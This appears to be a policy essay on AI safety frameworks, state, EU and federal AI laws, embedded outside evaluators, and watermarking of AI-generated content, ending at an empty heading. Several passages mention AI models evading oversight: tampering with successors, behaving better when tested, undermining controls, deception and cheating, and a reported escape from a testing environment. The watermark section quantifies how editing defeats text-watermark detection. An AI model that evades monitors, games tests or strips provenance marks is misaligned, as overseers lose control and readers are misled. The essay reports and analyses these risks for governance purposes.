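| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | No duty to stop | Go ahead only if the company judges the risk acceptable |
| Incidents | Share with other developers, from level 3 | Report to the state | Report to the EU's AI Office |
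| Changing the framework | Board approves, and the company publishes the change first | Company publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Company tells the AI Office |

The clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law is the duty to publish a safety framework and follow it, which California can now enforce. The state's legislature wrote in the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

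California's duty to report incidents went well beyond Anthropic's first policy, which promised only to exchange information with other developers once the company had level 3 models. But California requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights only after it leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm, while the EU code requires developers to report the theft itself within five days. California was also stricter than Anthropic in defining a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

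California's law requires companies to follow their own frameworks but does not require any particular safeguard, so a company can comply with a framework that has high thresholds and weak protections. The law may even discourage precise promises. A company that promises to test its models every three months breaks its framework and risks a fine if it is three days late, as Anthropic once was, but it would not if it had promised only to test them "regularly". Food regulators guard against weak safety plans by having inspectors judge the plans and test the meat. California has no equivalent for AI, and legislators have only begun to consider requiring outside evaluation.

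Neither state requires a developer to stop. The EU code comes closer, because its signatories agree not to develop or release a model unless they have determined that the risks are acceptable. But each company sets and applies its own criteria for "acceptable", so the effect of this commitment depends largely on whether the Commission is willing to challenge the company's judgement.

The laws may also miss some of the models they were meant to cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic has confirmed that this includes the later stages of training, which California also counts. If so, most of those models fall outside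 the American laws' definition of a frontier model, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic still publishes safety reports on them, but California's law may not require it to. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definition each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

### Would the laws exist without Anthropic?

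Anthropic published the first safety framework, its rivals followed, and the laws came last. This order is consistent with Anthropic's example having led to the laws, but others were also pushing for frameworks. ARC Evals was promoting them to developers generally. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI was already working on its own framework by then. In Seoul, governments got companies to promise frameworks by a fixed date, which best explains when Meta published its own. Without Anthropic, companies would probably still have published frameworks by 2025, though perhaps fewer and vaguer ones.

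The wording of SB 53 also suggests that it drew on the industry as a whole. Its main terms are frameworks, thresholds and mitigations, which the Seoul commitments also used. It has no safety levels and does not use the phrase "responsible scaling". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements to the governor's expert report. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. New York copied California, as Newsom had hoped when he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

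SB 1047 is the best available test of what company practice contributed. It shows that legislators wanted a law on catastrophic risk in 2024, when few companies had frameworks, so the demand for a law did not depend on an industry norm. Newsom's stated reason for vetoing it does not explain why he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models and uses the same figure of 10²⁶ operations. The bills differed more in the duties they imposed. SB 53 kept the requirement to write and follow a safety plan, which leading companies already did, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models. A ban on dangerous releases was also removed from New York's bill a few months later.

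This comparison is not conclusive, because SB 1047 also had much larger fines and far more powerful opponents, and by 2025 the governor had his own experts' report to rely on. But the two states' experience suggests that existing practice influenced what the laws contained more than whether they were enacted. Anthropic probably made frameworks appear earlier and in more detail, which gave legislators something specific to require. Its promise to pause had no such effect in the United States. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had made a similar promise, but none could show a governor how much a company would lose by keeping it.

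The argument that these laws are a form of regulatory capture is weaker than it was for table saws. Writing frameworks and reports is mostly a fixed cost, which normally favours big companies, but both states impose the full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. SB 53 therefore threatens start-ups much less than the rule on hazard plans threatened small slaughterhouses. Anthropic did benefit, because its large competitors now have to keep doing what it was already doing.

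### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy and assessed what the earlier versions had achieved. It thought the policy had worked well inside the company. To meet the level 3 standard, it had built programs called classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It also claimed some credit for its rivals' frameworks and for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

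Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a capability threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

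Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and the next level of safeguards looked too hard for one company to meet alone. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and called it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

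Anthropic therefore dropped the promise to pause. The previous version of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had still described itself as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once AI can do the work of the company's entire research staff, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a leading government could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that point are more modest and include ambitious security research, records of all its important AI development, and tests of how its models behave.

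Anthropic also began to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company does not treat as binding, though it will publicly grade its progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's released models and some that it uses only internally.

Some conditional promises to delay remain. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic would hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, if the company had a clear lead and could not make a strong case that the model was safe. It would also delay such a model if every competitor at that level had strong safety measures and its own were worse. It has not promised to stop if careless competitors are close behind, which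 it considers the more likely situation.

The revisions since February have been small. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic may still choose to pause. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 guaranteed access to the full reports for at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, and redefined the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

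California's law did not prevent any of this because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy is once again voluntary.

### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote about version 3.0 for the research institute GovAI, disliked it at first. They thought that without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and that publishing a worrying report while still releasing the model would not have the same effect. They feared that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use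 the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They noted that some people had lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise was binding.

Anthropic's promise to pause had been weaker than it looked, because the October 2024 version of its policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, so they were less worried about losing the promise.

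Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one company may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also found that the old policy gave it an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a pause. Banks that were short of capital had a similar incentive to underreport their trading risk.

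After studying the change more closely, Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view. They thought it was better for Anthropic to admit that it would not stop than to leave in place a promise it would break, or than to invoke the escape clause and argue that the extra risk was small. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of models that the public cannot use. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It must get an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the public report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

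The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise without that condition. It is also a better argument for a law than for giving up on pauses, because a legal duty to stop would bind careless developers too, at least where it applied. Williams and Freund similarly write that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong regulation.

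Anthropic's experience with thresholds supports the opposite conclusion. If California had written the 2023 safety levels into law, developers would now have a legal duty to stop at thresholds that Anthropic itself, which set them, could not reliably detect. Banking regulators made this kind of mistake with value at risk and took more than 15 years to correct it. The evidence from version 3.0 is therefore a good reason not to codify those particular thresholds, but it does not show that no law could impose a duty to stop.

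### Slowing down together

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, Amodei (2026) revived the idea of a pause in a different form. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that developers must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. This is consistent with version 3.0, since he asked the whole industry to slow down and did not offer to do it alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, responded favourably. But Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race, which gave it an obvious interest in a slower one.

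In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text before the later stages of training. No developer would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal has the same structure as Anthropic's 2023 policy, except that companies would share the limits. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's measurements on 4 December. He warned that the measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become much more capable without reaching the limit.

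## Outside evaluators and the federal bills of 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that staff from outside organisations would work inside the two companies and check their safety work. Legislators were already trying to make outside checks compulsory. Illinois's legislature had passed a bill requiring audits of large AI developers, and members of Congress had introduced a stricter one, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic was also showing congressional offices its own draft bill. After Politico published that draft on 16 October, longtime campaigners for AI safety laws accused the company of protecting itself.

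### From testing models to inspecting companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a model with harmful aims could start running without supervision or tamper with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the argument, but food companies reached a similar view after finding that testing finished products was a poor way to catch contamination.

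In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and urged other leading developers to do the same. He wanted evaluators to check whether companies keep their safety commitments, examine how they train their models and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

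Anthropic chose METR, the non-profit that had helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports. Six METR employees now have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information. Its other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and fewer rights to publish.

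On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on the missing evidence. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where they would most want to check it.

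OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's pledge on 12 September by promising "employee level" access too. Two months later the company named four evaluators: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Each has an agreed task. Six Apollo employees will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication, but Apollo may publicly explain what limited its work.

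NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, though he is glad that OpenAI did this much voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and that it did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

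A harsher critique, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a company might have to decline to audit it. METR's openness about the redactions suggests that it is more independent than SE Gyges allows, but it could not reverse them. SE Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, since Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

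Embedded evaluation is a new practice at two companies and not yet an industry norm. Both companies adopted it after legislators proposed compulsory audits, so the prospect of a law may have encouraged them.

### What Illinois would require

Illinois's SB 315 would require large AI developers to undergo independent third-party audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, much as California and New York do. Because it has no licensing system for auditors, it would give developers more choice over who audits them than the federal bill would.

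The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026. In October the journalist Shakeel Hashim listed it with the California and New York laws in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). This suggests, but does not prove, that the governor had signed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. One of these sponsors, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had escaped from its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending in committee.

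The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set different duties for developers of different sizes. A "large" developer is one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would need relevant experience but not a licence. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

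The bill defines a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Such a developer would also need a licensed verifier, called an independent verification organisation. The yearly auditor checks only whether the company follows its plan, but the verifier would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. This would close the main gap in California's law, which a company can satisfy by following a weak plan. The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and may find both very hard to estimate.

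To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the Commerce Department that its methods are adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry. METR might find the independence requirement awkward. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended fixes. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only if its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

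The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials could see the full version, and the Commerce Department could review a redaction that seemed too broad. No official has that role in Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

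The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer used it only internally. In the most urgent cases, the secretary could do so without warning. Suppose the secretary serves such an order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The order lapses by 15 April unless the secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. A judge could review the evidence only after a final order, although the developer could challenge the law's constitutionality sooner. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

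This power has a serious gap because the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes most of those Anthropic released in 2026. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it.

### How Anthropic's draft differs

Anthropic turned its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals it had published in June, into a draft bill. The company had been sharing the draft confidentially with congressional offices.

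| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Verifiers of very large developers need a licence, but yearly auditors do not | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Who pays | Developers may pay yearly auditors, but not according to the result. Verifiers must follow rules on funding and conflicts of interest | Developers may pay evaluators, but not according to the result |
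| Blocking a model | Secretary of commerce issues an order, and courts can review it later | Commerce Department must first persuade a federal judge |
| Rulemaking | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments | Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe |
| State laws | States may not impose new duties on disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting | Much the same, and states may not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

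Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act are more alike than the debate about them suggested. Both define a catastrophe as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as California does. Both would require evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical and nuclear weapons, and crimes such as theft or assault that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

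*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bill would prevent any other agency or official from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which would make the secretary's emergency orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

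### Preemption

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A narrower draft by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. The FRONTIER Act would ban only state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but with no time limit. States could still protect children and apply general laws to AI companies.

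The sponsors want one national standard instead of differing state rules. OpenAI had made a similar proposal in June, to write the main state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". It would give developers a single set of rules, but states could no longer experiment the way Wisconsin did when it required lap belts before the federal government did. Hashim thinks both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override the main laws in California, New York and Illinois.

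The FRONTIER Act gives large developers at least a year to publish a framework and get their first audit, but it sets no starting date for preemption. If preemption applied as soon as the bill passed, states might be unable to enforce their own rules before the federal ones began.

### The case against the draft

Critics object first to the evaluators' incentives. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities had a similar incentive to please their customers. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act's yearly auditors, but that bill at least adds a licensed verifier for the biggest companies.

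They also think the draft would make it too hard to stop a dangerous model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored California's law, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now.

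Finally, the draft would be hard to update. It would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department write stronger rules, so only Congress could respond when the technology changed. Hashim found this indefensible in a company that expects rapid AI progress. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, which, according to Quartz (2026), was to keep state rules unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

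### The case for the draft

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* quotes the company as saying it had to switch them off for all its customers to comply. Two policy analysts who often oppose AI regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, warned that such arbitrary and unexplained orders would make companies release new models more slowly (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*). The draft was not yet public, so they were not defending it, but their argument supports involving a judge, as the draft would.

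Hashim preferred the provisions in Anthropic's draft on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the consultant Mark Neely (2026) credited Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he thought far more useful than voluntary principles. But he doubted that a company should write the test for its own liability, and warned that details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent" would matter most.

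Anthropic also wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a mistake with advanced AI, unlike ordinary workplace dangers, may be impossible to undo. He notes that even in a workplace case, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to suspend a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, partly because most of the government's information might come from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

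A mistaken order under the FRONTIER Act could cost a company six weeks of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, an unconvinced judge could leave a model running that went on to kill people. When the danger is both imminent and catastrophic, the second mistake is much worse. But the June order shows that officials may use such a power abruptly, so Anthropic's request for early court review is reasonable. The judge could still consider the government's expertise and weigh the harm on both sides.

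### Anthropic's response

A spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". A few days later Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. He added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped would become law.

Cimino conceded most on preemption, where he said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He defended the role of the courts, because the power to stop a model needs safeguards against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never use that power. He pointed out that the figures for the size of a catastrophe came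 from California law, and said it was probably time to reconsider them.

In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes. He said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This makes a deliberate plan by Amodei less likely, but it is not very reassuring, because a company's lobbyists can put its interests into a bill without instructions from the top.

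### Should a leading firm write the rule?

Anthropic's draft limited the government's power over every developer, including Anthropic, so it does not look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. Mowshowitz thinks the company was more worried about rules aimed at itself than about the lack of rules for everyone, and the June order makes that believable.

The draft was best on subjects where Anthropic had technical experience, such as security and containment. It was weakest on who may evaluate the company, what counts as safe and when the government can stop a model, all areas where a stronger rule would take decisions away from the company. Anthropic had already accepted outside evaluators, but it had chosen them and limited what they could publish. The draft would have made outside evaluation compulsory but left developers much of that control.

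Independent drafting does not guarantee a good rule either, as the computing threshold in Obernolte and Trahan's bill shows. Anthropic knew how much computing power its models had used but did not publish that information until December. Legislators need such information from leading firms before they choose a threshold, and they can ask for it without letting those firms write the clauses on licensing and enforcement.

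Making the draft public also helped. Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to change the preemption clause, after critics had compared its text with the FRONTIER Act line by line. While the draft was confidential, the congressional offices that received it had only the company's account of what the rule should be.

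## Marking AI-generated images, audio and text

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required AI developers to mark the images, audio, video and text that their systems produce, so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. For images, the law mostly codified what leading companies already did, but for text it came before the practice. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that OpenAI had developed a way to mark text but decided not to use it. OpenAI reversed that decision only once the law applied.

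DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marks, which are signals in the content that software can detect, from labels, which are visible notices telling people that AI made the content.

### Signed metadata

One way to mark a file is to attach a signed record of its origin. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of a project that Adobe began in 2019 and another by the BBC and Microsoft. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the record, called a manifest. In outline, it works like this:

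1. The camera or program that makes the file writes down where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the content, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.
4. A checking program verifies the signature and calculates the hash again. If the two hashes differ, somebody has changed the content since the signing.

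The signature makes the record hard to alter but not hard to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and uploading, resizing or converting a file can also delete it. A missing record therefore proves very little. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that checkers would have to treat unmarked content as suspect to deter people from removing records, and that genuine photographs would then need records too. Camera makers have begun to add them, starting with Leica's M11-P in October 2023.

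Even an intact record may be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA, found that the specifications did not achieve their stated security goals. The paper called C2PA a promising idea but advised against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A valid record also shows only how somebody made a file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that the event in the picture and the caption still need to be checked separately.

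### Watermarks in images and audio

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. In Google DeepMind's SynthID, one neural network changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the changes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that SynthID's robustness to common edits is over 99%, but adds that no watermark is safe from a determined attacker who knows exactly how it works.

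A watermark usually holds less information than a signed record, so the two work well together. OpenAI has attached signed C2PA records to its images since 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company added SynthID watermarks to images in May 2026 and to audio in July. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to its checking tool, which looks for both marks and reports an inconclusive result if it finds neither.

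### Watermarks in text

Text that people copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but watermarking uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The real method runs many contests between possible words, but a version with one contest shows the idea:

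1. The key and the four preceding words give every possible next word a hidden value of 0 or 1, with equal chances.
2. The model draws two candidates at random, using its normal probabilities. It may draw the same word twice.
3. If the candidates have different values, the model writes the one with a 1. Otherwise it writes either.

When the two candidates are different words, there is a 75% chance that at least one has a 1. When they are the same word, the chance is 50%. If they differ 40% of the time, the share of words with a 1 is:

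0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50% = 60%

In text written without the key, the share of 1s is about 50%. To check a passage, somebody with the key works out the hidden values and counts the 1s. An unmarked passage of 200 words has about 100 of them, and has 117 or more about 1% of the time. A detector that flags passages with at least 117 will catch about 69% of marked ones, which have 120 on average. With 400 words, a detector with the same 1% false alarm rate will catch about 95%.

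The example also shows why the method works badly on facts and computer code. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates will almost always be "Mathematica", so the key can't affect which word is chosen.

Editing one word can change up to five hidden values, because each value depends on the word itself and the four before it. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance that all five words behind a value are unchanged is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A marked passage of 200 words then has only about 105 words with a 1, and the detector catches about 5% of such passages.

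OpenAI's own method, textGrain, has similar weaknesses. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's test results. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) about psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics, and detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed.

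Suppose a fact-checker tests 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, 100 of them from ChatGPT. If nobody has edited those 100, the detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If people have changed a quarter of the words and detection falls to 17%, it finds 17 and still wrongly flags 9, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

Even a correctly detected watermark does not prove that AI wrote the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release drafted by a person could carry Claude's mark because Claude translated or tidied it. Anthropic says a light proofread may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but a translation carries the mark throughout.

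### How widely companies use marks

C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven. Adobe builds the standard into its editing software, and Google puts SynthID in images from its Nano Banana models. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company now marks text from every Claude model on its published list, including several released before the law applied. For some older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control the randomness of word choice.

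Membership is a poor measure of how often the public sees a mark. In early 2025 Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. That October, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five social platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded a fake video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms the same month, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. The figures may have improved, since these tests predate the European and Californian duties, but the tests show that marks do little for the public unless platforms keep and display them.

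### What the laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a performance standard for marking AI output, without specifying a technique or a numerical threshold. Output must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The methods must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

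A code of practice, published in June 2026, is much more specific and comes close to a design standard. Signing it is voluntary, as with the EU's code for the most powerful models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that most content needs at least two layers of marking. The code describes signed metadata and invisible watermarks. It does not name C2PA, but IPTC, a standards body for the news media, says no other technology fits the code's description of the metadata. A watermark is enough for text that cannot carry metadata, and passages under 200 tokens need no mark.

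The EU also requires businesses that publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to label them visibly. Text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for is exempt. These duties began on 2 August 2026, as did the duty to mark output for new AI systems. A late amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to mark their output.

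California's legislature postponed the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to 2 August 2026. CREATe, a copyright research centre, calls the act "very similar" to the EU's rule, though the California law does not cover text. Developers with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, audio and video, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. The hidden disclosure must be consistent with industry standards and, as far as technically feasible, very hard to remove, but the law does not prescribe a technique. From January 2027, large platforms must show users any origin data they find and must not knowingly remove it. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer buyers a similar disclosure feature.

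China has the most prescriptive labelling rules. In force since September 2025, they require a record in the file's metadata and a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. Platforms must check the metadata and label the AI-generated content they find.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date for developers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
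| Content to mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Images, audio, video and text |
| Technique | None in the act, but the code describes signed metadata and watermarks | None, but the mark must fit industry standards | Metadata, with watermarks optional |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) | $5,000 per violation per day | Depends on other laws |

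### Company practice or government first?

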